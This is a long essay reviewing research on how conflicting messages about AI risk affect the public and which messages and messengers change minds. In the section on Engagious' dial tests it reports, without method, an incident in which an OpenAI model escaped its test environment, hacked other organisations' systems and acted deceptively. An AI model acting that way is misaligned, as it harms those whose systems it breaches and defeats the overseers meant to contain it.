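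AI companies make both hopeful and frightening claims about the same technology. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Many people already doubt companies' warnings because the companies have something to sell, and they can doubt the promise of cures for the same reason.

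Political leaders change what they say about AI risk. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

*Conflictive Uncertainty*, a review of research on why people dislike conflicting information, defines such information as logically inconsistent claims. Amodei's claims don't meet that definition, because an AI able to cure cancer might well be able to do great harm. Even Trump's claims could be consistent, since he could want guardrails against dangers other than extinction. But few people check whether two news stories are logically compatible, so claims like these can feel contradictory anyway.

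### How far apart the experts are

In a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks, but the survey did not define it, so some respondents may have differed over what the term means.

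When the researchers wrote down their biggest worry about AI, no answer dominated. Malicious use was the most common, at 11%, and only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about keeping AI under human control, superintelligence and unspecified safety problems in separate categories from existential risk. Even adding all of these to the 3% would bring it to at most 11%.

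The 3% also doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is. Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. A researcher could give that estimate and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. If one newspaper accurately reported the 5% estimate and another accurately reported that only 3% of researchers worry most about extinction, people who read both would see a conflict that may not exist.

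Researchers and the public differ more about AI's benefits than about its harms. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey from 2023. But both groups picked the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Only about 5% of the researchers invited completed their survey. They answered in June and July 2024, and might answer differently now because AI has advanced a great deal since then.

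*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts contributes to the public's conflicted views. It may, but only if people notice the disagreement. They could also have mixed feelings simply because AI has helped them with a letter and a friend has lost a job because of it.

### What would count as evidence

Mixed messages could affect people in at least five ways, and a person could show several of them at once.

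| Possible effect | What would count as evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Confusion | People feel less sure what is true, and their answers change from one month to the next |
| Distrust of all sides | People think every messenger is less honest, including those who took no part in the dispute |
| Resignation | People still think the danger is real, but stop looking for information and see no point in acting |
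| Settled ambivalence | People rate both the benefits and the risks as high, can give reasons for each, and answer the same way months later |
| Reliance on whoever feels familiar | People's views move towards those of their friends or usual news sources |

Each test of mixed messages needs a comparison group that hears consistent messages, which a single poll can't provide. If confused people report hearing more conflicting messages than others do, the messages may have confused them, or people who were already confused may be more likely to see messages as conflicting.

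### Lessons from coffee, carbohydrates and vaccines

Rebekah Nagler, who studies health communication at the University of Minnesota, has done much of the research on conflicting health advice. MJA InSight+ (2014) describes Nagler's survey of 631 Americans, in which 72% reported medium or high exposure to contradictory information about nutrition. Those who reported the most exposure were more confused about nutrition in general.

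Experiments show more clearly that conflicting messages cause confusion. In *Confusion and nutritional backlash from news media exposure*, a study of 901 American adults, participants who read contradictory news about carbohydrates and fats became more confused than those who read consistent news about the same foods, so the subject alone can't explain the confusion. They also became more confused than people who read nothing, and more inclined to "backlash", meaning irritation with dietary advice and the research behind it.

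The irritation can spread to advice that nobody disputes. The University of Minnesota reports a later experiment, led by Nagler, in which people saw conflicting health information and then advertisements for widely recommended healthy habits. They resisted the advertisements more than other participants did and thought less of the habits. Backlash against health recommendations and research in general accounted for most of this effect.

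It may also matter who is disagreeing. Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson (2021), in *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers*, surveyed 676 people in Britain. Conflicting information from television and online news was associated with more confusion, and conflicting information from health professionals with more backlash. Conflicting information on social media was associated with less backlash. Perhaps people expect arguments among strangers online but not among doctors. A one-off survey can't establish that, but if the same is true of AI, a public quarrel between scientists would damage trust in experts more than arguments on X would.

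A messenger who sounds certain can lose more credibility when the message changes. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes a randomised trial in which people read either a confident announcement about COVID-19 vaccines or one that admitted uncertainty. At first, both groups were equally willing to be vaccinated. After both read conflicting information, willingness fell further in the group that had read the confident announcement, although the final gap between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. By this logic, a president who calls a danger a hoax and later accepts safeguards against it would lose more credibility than one who said at the start that nobody knew. Loyal supporters may forgive the change, however, which the trial didn't test.

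Mixed messages also seem to leave some people resigned. In a British focus group described in *Why would I need more?*, a 75-year-old woman recalled being told that something was good for her, "And then a year later, this is going to kill you". Some of the older participants had little motivation to look at educational material on diet because the advice had changed. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Conflicting messages lower people's desire to share and seek health information* makes a similar point about the wider public.

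Findings about conflicting nutrition advice apply only partly to AI. Everyone has to eat, so conflicting advice about food bears on every meal, whereas people can ignore the argument about AI and extinction for months. Nutrition also has a core of settled advice that backlash can damage, while catastrophic AI risk does not. Warnings about that risk also seldom include anything for the listener to do.

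The research is most likely to apply to AI risks that come with practical advice. Someone tired of hearing experts argue about the end of the world might also ignore a warning that criminals can copy a relative's voice. Researchers could test this by adapting Nagler's experiment, using a warning about voice scams in place of the advice about healthy habits.

Health research is less useful for understanding conflicts between scientists and politicians. *Public perceptions of conflicting information surrounding COVID-19*, a national survey of American adults, covered disagreement among politicians and among health experts, but had no room for direct questions about disagreement between the two groups. People face that kind of disagreement about AI if they hear a Nobel laureate warn of extinction and a president call it a hoax.

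### Hearing both sides about AI

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of mixed messages about AI. In March 2020, the researchers showed a short definition of AI to 1,936 American adults from a random-sample panel. One group also read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third read both claims, in random order, and a fourth read neither. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

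Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 among people who heard the hopeful claim, 2.41 among those who heard the frightening one, 2.55 among those who heard both and 2.50 among those who heard neither. Only the difference between the first two groups was too large to attribute to chance. People who heard both claims supported AI about as much as people who heard neither.

The experiment gives no sign that mixed messages push people into opposing camps. An average can hide a split, but if half the group that read both claims had become keener on AI and half more hostile, their individual scores would have spread out. Those scores were slightly closer together than in any other group. The test was mild, though, because each claim was a single sentence and ChatGPT didn't exist yet. Bingaman and colleagues also measured support for AI, so their participants could have been confused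 or suspicious without the results showing it.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) hints that messages about AI can confuse people. Some of the study's 2,142 American participants read that AI helps the environment, and others read that it harms it. Both groups rated their own knowledge of the subject about four or five points lower, on a 100-point scale, than people who had read nothing. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people had not previously reconciled the two stories. New facts may also simply remind people how little they know. Each version still moved its readers' opinions a good deal in the direction of the text.

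Distrust can spread to messengers who did nothing to cause it. *Generative AI and Disinformation* predicted that an alarming article about AI-generated falsehoods would make Dutch readers uncertain and send them to journalists for verified facts. In an experiment with 658 people, the article didn't make readers more uncertain, but they trusted journalism less after reading it. This is evidence against the idea that people who feel they see doubtful claims everywhere will turn to a reliable source. The result may not apply to arguments about extinction, though, because the article gave readers a specific reason to doubt what they see in the news, and those arguments don't.

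*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) comes closer than any other study to varying expert agreement about AI. In two experiments, messages that scientists agree about AI made people perceive more agreement. This led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which in turn increased support for AI research. The messages were about AI's benefits, so the experiments can't show how people respond when they learn that scientists agree about a danger or are divided over one. A direct test would compare people told that most AI researchers share a concern, people told that researchers are split over it, and people told neither.

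### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings fear that the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. Each participant saw five headlines with opening lines, all about the same kind of story. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

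In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The one sign of distraction came in May, among 3,000 Americans and Britons, when the rated impact of present harms dropped by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop did not appear again in a larger test. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, which makes some chance findings likely, and after they corrected for this the drop was borderline statistically significant.

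This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals forget about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't show how people react to conflicting messages, because nobody saw an extinction headline next to one calling such fears overblown. Institutions may also respond differently from individuals, since it is harder for a parliament to legislate on two risks at once than for a voter to worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that extinction stories could still affect what institutions fund and regulate.

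Gilardi said in a University of Zurich announcement that public debate about AI "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Some people already take that view. University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* lists four competing accounts of AI that Gilardi and other researchers identified. One is about the risk of extinction, one is about present harms, and one is about the case for speeding up development. The fourth is that policies should deal with present and existential risks together.

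### Why some people reject the extinction warning

If conflict between experts were the main reason people dismiss warnings, they might be expected to mention it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, and had them explain why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the answers of the 342 who disagreed. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement.)

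The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more, particularly climate change. Another 23% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22% that it wasn't a threat yet. Fewer people said that humans would always control AI (9%) or pointed to its benefits (9%), and 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. One respondent doubted the danger because Siri couldn't reliably transcribe a text message. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed since then.

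Rethink Priorities reports eight themes in people's responses, and none is about experts disagreeing or the people giving the warning being dishonest. This is weak evidence against conflict as a cause of people's beliefs, because the question asked them to respond to a sentence, and they may not have been thinking about who signed it. Rethink Priorities also points out that people don't always know why they believe something. The participants were volunteers from Prolific, and the sample wasn't weighted to match the population.

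Many of these people disagreed with only part of the statement. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others thought that AI needed careful monitoring but wouldn't kill everyone. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, though some of those who disagreed would probably still support safety rules. The signatories presumably included the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to show how serious they were, but it gave people another reason to disagree.

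Among people who disagreed, 43% of younger respondents said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older ones. They answered in 2023, when it was easier to think that powerful AI was a long way off. That reason can stop applying as AI advances, unlike the belief that machines will always do as they are told.

### Have people given up?

*AI and the power of narratives*, written by Ibison for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty organisation, argues that stories in which AI either saves or ends the world leave most people afraid and powerless. Ibison offers no measurements, and the poll results are mixed. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who wanted to ban or delay advanced AI were less likely than others to look for information about it. They may have given up, but they may also have already made up their minds or never been very interested.

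Other evidence doesn't look like resignation. Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, and thousands of residents have gone to council meetings to speak about data centres. But people can want restraint without believing it will happen, and the residents were mostly worried about water. A better test would randomly show people either conflicting or consistent messages, then ask whether they think the public can influence how AI develops.

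### Hope and fear together

Polls often treat hope and fear as opposites, which hides anyone who feels both. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, avoids this by measuring perceived benefits and risks separately. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that a substantial share of people say they are equally excited and concerned when a survey offers that option. At most 39% of Americans chose that answer in Pew's 2026 survey, since the rest were either more concerned or more excited. Some of them hold a balanced view, but others may have picked the middle because they had no view.

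People who know a lot about AI are more likely to see both its risks and its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who compared 2,352 AI scientists with the public and sorted both into groups by how they saw those risks and benefits.

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
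| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Hope and fear together were about twice as common among people who study AI for a living as among the public, which suggests that the combination is not a sign of confusion. Scientists have a professional reason to see benefits in their own field, but that would explain a purely positive view better than an ambivalent one. Confusion is more likely among people in the "ambiguous" group, the largest among the public.

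Following the news may also encourage both support for AI and worry about it. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans in December 2022 about AI image generators. People who followed technology news closely were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to believe that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

It is reasonable to feel both hopeful and afraid about AI. Suppose a bus driver thinks that AI has a 50% chance of producing a major cancer treatment and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The driver has good reason for both feelings, and the more powerful the driver expects AI to become, the stronger those reasons are. The driver would be confused only if the beliefs contradicted each other, such as believing that AI will never be able to do anything important and that it will soon take over the world.

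A reasonable mix of hope and fear about AI can still be unstable. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) argues that everyone has several ways of thinking about an issue, some of them competing, and that what matters is how strong each one is and how people apply it. If so, a person might sound hopeful after a story about AI and cancer and fearful after one about a rogue AI, without having learned anything that should change their estimate of the risk. But Annenberg found that people's views of AI's effect on the country were fairly stable over a few months, which suggests that the latest story doesn't simply replace them.

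Ambivalence may also make people slower to act. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a study of young women's intentions to get the HPV vaccine, cites research in which information about both benefits and side effects made people more ambivalent and more reluctant to follow health advice. Hesitating over a vaccine leaves a person unprotected, whereas someone who hesitates about AI may want its developers to slow down, which is itself a policy preference.

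Hope and fear about AI may have different sources. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites Schepman and Rodway's finding that positive attitudes to AI are associated with trust in general, while negative attitudes are associated with distrust of corporations. A person who trusts most people but not big companies could therefore expect AI to cure diseases and still fear what its makers will do with it.

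## What changes people's minds about AI risk?

An hour's talk, a few minutes' reading or one alarming example can leave non-specialists saying they are more worried about AI. Campaigners and researchers have recorded such changes several times since 2025, mostly right after people received the message. Few of these tests had a control group, and most changed the message and the messenger together, so it's unclear which persuaded people.

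### From company heads' warnings to a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious planned to start with problems people already worry about, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risk, and then propose regulation.

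In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Between the two rounds, full details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked into other organisations' systems and acted deceptively. Engagious cut the three company heads from the script and told this story instead. Most participants had not heard it before, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

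Someone who distrusts Altman can dismiss his prediction more easily than an event that embarrassed his own company. A strong reaction would also be consistent with Kasperson and colleagues' work on nuclear accidents. But participants were still relying on a messenger, since most of them first heard about the incident from Engagious' script. After a forecast from three men with a stake in the matter, they were hearing a stranger's account of something that had already happened.

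Engagious therefore changed the message along with the messenger. It also added to the second script an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which participants didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing". No group heard the old script in August, so any of these changes could have contributed. Engagious' summary gives no sample size and reports no follow-up.

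Conservatives and liberals also had different doubts about regulation. Conservatives accepted it grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

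Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. This doesn't show that optimism fails in general, because Engagious wrote the arguments for both sides, and a company with money at stake might make a better case for its products.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Co-author Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that chatbots understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

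*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50% beforehand to 70% afterwards.

The rise in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares counted as 50% and 70%. A median can jump a whole range when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one.

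People who were new to the subject moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Had already heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
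| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This makes sense if newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time and everyone else had already made up their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found something similar when AI experts read articles about AI safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to rule out chance. At Harvard, the fall among experts came from only two people.

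However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People whom Soares had just impressed might have underestimated how much they had known beforehand, while those who were unmoved might have overestimated it. That could have produced part of the pattern even if newcomers were no easier to persuade.

The audience was also unusual. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the arguments. People who found the book's title ridiculous could also choose not to attend.

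Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and there was no control group. Outside news probably didn't change people's minds in a single hour, but some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to him, even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the results exaggerate the effect. Nobody surveyed the audience again later.

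People's confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It may be, but people often feel surer of themselves after hearing a fluent speaker, whether or not the speaker is right.

### Three minutes of reading

Much shorter messages also seem to have an effect. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. They took an average of three minutes to read the text and answer the survey questions. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned: 27% slightly, 31% moderately and 21% much more. Only 2% said they were less concerned, and 81% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

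Wilson didn't measure anyone's concern before they read the text. Instead, Wilson asked readers whether it had "impacted" their concern, and offered three answers for an increase but only one for a decrease. The 79% is therefore the share of people who believed that the text had affected them, or thought they should say so. Wilson could have avoided this problem by comparing the concern of people who had read the text with that of a group who had read nothing.

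Wilson paid 80 of the participants, whom he recruited through Prolific. The other 20 were his friends and family, whom he thanks for putting up with months of conversation about AI risks, so some had probably heard the arguments already. They may also have wanted to be kind to him. Wilson wants to build a mass movement to slow AI down. He didn't follow up with any of the 100 participants to see whether their concern had lasted.

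One of the four texts reported that many experts are worried. Another explained how an AI could pursue its goals too literally, and a third compared humanity to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. The fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI, starting with small mishaps such as an automated email that threatens a lawyer.

The story had the largest average effect, and 84% of its readers said they were more concerned. But 80% of those who read about the experts' worries said the same, after spending less than half as long on the survey. Only about 25 people read each text, so the differences could easily be due to chance. If the results held up in a larger study, they would suggest that experts' opinions can persuade people about as well as an explanation of the danger.

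Wilson's conversations were less encouraging. Many people reacted as the bus driver's neighbour did, saying that people always fear new technology and that disaster never follows. Telling them that experts were worried convinced only some. He had more success when he replied that no law of nature guarantees that humans will survive, and that people had reduced the danger from nuclear weapons because so many took it seriously.

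### A chatbot built to persuade

A conversation can address a particular person's doubts, which a leaflet can't. Mikhail Samin, who talks to people ranging from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff about the danger that AI will kill everyone, listens to their questions for clues about what they don't know. *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (Samin, 2025) describes a chatbot designed to do the same.

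After a message, the chatbot asks users to rate how helpful it was on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The announcement reports 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. One person gave a zero and commented that they had already been convinced.

That zero illustrates the problem with the scale, which combines helpfulness with persuasion. A user who already agreed could give a very low score to a message they thought excellent, and a sceptic could give a fairly high score to one that was merely informative. The ratings also came only from people who chose to talk to a chatbot about AI risk and then answered its question, so they exclude anyone who closed the window in irritation. Samin mentions no control group or later survey, so the announcement's title claims much more than 24 ratings can support.

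### The case for concrete harms

Some campaigners think that talking about extinction is a mistake, even if the danger is real. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise the public, and give three psychological reasons:

1. People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend themselves against them by dismissing the message.
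2. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast that AI will rapidly improve itself sounds unrealistic.
3. People engage most with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues prefer to start with harms that people can picture, such as losing a job or seeing a child become attached to a chatbot. They point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent warnings. Searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025, when the news covered the death of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. This pattern shows that people look up stories in the news, but not that they would have ignored extinction given the same coverage.

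An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four of the messages and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

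This method ranks messages well because people can't call everything important. But it can't show whether a message works, since one theme would still come last even if all 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition. The survey also didn't compare people's willingness before and after reading, so it shows only what they thought would move them.

Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. One better message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

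The result for weapons of mass destruction doesn't fit the first psychological reason well, since such weapons also remind people of death. Trippenbach and colleagues think security worries at the time raised the score. People have also seen pictures of Hiroshima, which is part of the paper's explanation for why a 1983 film about nuclear war changed opinion. Perhaps people can face the thought of mass death if they have some idea of what it would look like. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their psychological explanations directly on AI.

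### Does the case hold up?

Many in the Harvard audience became more worried after an hour of discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title Trippenbach and colleagues single out as the kind of message that most people would dismiss. Few of Wilson's readers reacted against texts about losing control of AI. Both groups were unusual, but Hoes and Gilardi's randomised controlled experiments also found that headlines about extinction made people take the danger somewhat more seriously.

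Extinction messages can therefore change what people believe. But Trippenbach and colleagues' main claim is about what people do, and people can change their beliefs without acting on them. None of those studies measured whether anyone joined a campaign or wrote to a politician.

The most relevant evidence on action comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes the lab's plan to present different AI harms to randomly chosen groups, then measure intentions and actions such as signing a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports the results of the lab's trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger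 was the only emotion that predicted action.

Extinction came last in both tests, although they used different methods in different countries. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental theme, so jobs might have lost to the environment there too. Another reason for caution is that Trippenbach and colleagues found, in American focus groups, that people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, not a matter for politics.

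More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a promise to act. But that figure covers the whole trial, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded them. The post also reports a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at that foundation, write that concern held steady at around 60%.

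As further evidence, the post compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition is much easier than going to a protest. The town's council also had the power to refuse the project, while no single council can prevent human extinction. People may respond better to local harms partly because they can do something about them.

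Engagious' tests support part of the argument for concrete harms, since the successful script began with jobs, children and privacy. But the script then turned to catastrophe, which participants took seriously once they had heard about a real incident, so a catastrophic risk can evidently be concrete too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports, so a vivid victim may matter more than whether the harm has happened.

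Giving people nearer dates for a danger did little to raise their concern in Menon and Zhang's experiment, and Menon told UC Merced that Americans' beliefs about automation risks are "stubborn". A nearer date doesn't make a danger vivid because it gives people nothing to picture, unlike a neighbour who has lost a job.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. In Engagious' first round, people supported the proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners may not have to persuade people about extinction first. But Trippenbach and colleagues concede that politicians could stop at something narrower, such as age limits for chatbots, which would not prevent a model from escaping its test environment.

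Campaigners can also argue for AI regulation on grounds other than extinction and everyday harm. *UK Compass*, a report on British political messages, found that presenting regulation as a way to limit billionaires' power over technology was the only approach it tested that appealed to both Green voters and voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. People may support regulation for that reason without becoming more worried about AI.

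### The same message from different messengers

To find out how much the messenger matters, researchers have to keep the message the same. Earlier work on AI and extinction didn't do this. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, for example, used a video of Elon Musk, a CNN report about Stephen Hawking and articles from Salon and Vox, each with a different message.

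In the best experiment so far, Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to five groups. Four groups read that AI either helps or harms the environment, in a text from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far each of the other groups differed from it.

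| Source | "AI helps the environment" | "AI harms the environment" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist | +20.4 | −28.4 |
| News outlet | +20.7 | −30.4 |

Changing the message moved the average by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by two points at most. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, how much people preferred a fridge with AI to an ordinary one. With so many outcomes, that result could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating with four kinds of messenger, in which again only the message mattered.

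This is good evidence that scientists and journalists are about equally persuasive on this subject. It is weaker evidence that messengers don't matter, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so readers in both groups could have believed the scientists. The gap in trust between scientists and journalists was also fairly small. In Edelman's American poll, technology journalists trailed scientists by only half as much as chief executives did. Hovland and Weiss found a much larger effect when they compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*.

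The subject may also affect how much the messenger matters. The texts gave readers facts about energy use, which sound checkable no matter who reports them. A claim that AI could escape human control depends more on the speaker's judgement, so readers have more reason to consider who is making it.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that addresses the question more directly. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at an imitation social media post about an AI risk. The post appeared to come from one of six sources: scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Half of the 12 versions described a visible risk and half an invisible one. Participants reported their trust in AI before and after seeing the post, and also rated the post's credibility and their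 fear of AI.

The published description covers the design and data but not the findings. Only about 106 people saw each source, so the experiment could miss modest differences between sources. Such differences are also harder to detect in China, where Edelman's respondents trusted nearly every messenger. Running the experiment in the US or Britain would better test whether people discount a company's warning.

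An AI can itself be an effective messenger. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing political views when they thought the message came from an AI rather than a person. Participants assumed that AI doesn't intend to persuade, isn't inherently biased and has access to a lot of information. Samin's chatbot could benefit from the same assumptions, although Samin built it to persuade.

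### How to build a better test

In *Who are Effective and Trustworthy Messengers for Election-Related Communications?*, Sherlock, Hopkins and Moore first tested several messages about election misinformation, then paired the most effective ones with different messengers. This is a useful model for studying messengers, because if nobody believes a message no matter who delivers it, all the messengers will look equally ineffective.

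Researchers could use the 2023 extinction statement to test how the messenger affects people's beliefs about AI risk. Both independent scientists and company heads signed it, so researchers could honestly attribute the same words to either. One group would read it as the view of scientists, another as the view of company heads, and a third as the view of the non-profit that organised it. A fourth would read it with no source, a comparison missing from Hovland and Weiss's study, and a fifth would read nothing.

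The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30% of people think a catastrophe is likely after reading the statement from company heads, and 35% do after reading it from scientists. Researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group, or 7,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual standard of statistical significance. Brodeur and colleagues had about 430 per group.

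Explaining Engagious' result would take a different study, with four groups. Two would read about the escaped OpenAI model and two would read a general warning. In each pair, one group would get the text from a company head and the other from an independent scientist. If the incident persuaded conservatives whoever described it, the message made the difference. If conservatives believed the scientist's general warning as readily as the story of the incident, the problem in July was probably the company heads.

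Friends are the hardest messengers to test, because researchers can't assign someone a friend. They could ask each volunteer to name two friends, then randomly choose which friend gets a warning about AI from the volunteer and which gets the same text from the research team. The volunteers would have to forward the text without adding anything, which isn't how friends normally talk. But the experiment would show whether the high trust that people say they have in their friends makes the warning more convincing.

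Researchers should also question everyone again at least a month later, since the advantage of trusted sources in Hovland and Weiss's experiment didn't last that long.

Even a lasting effect in a survey may not carry over to a real campaign. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment aimed at about 148,000 voters in the Houston area during the 2024 presidential election. Survey experiments had found that similar messages greatly increased trust in elections, but the campaign did not increase it. People at home can ignore messages that survey participants have agreed to read.
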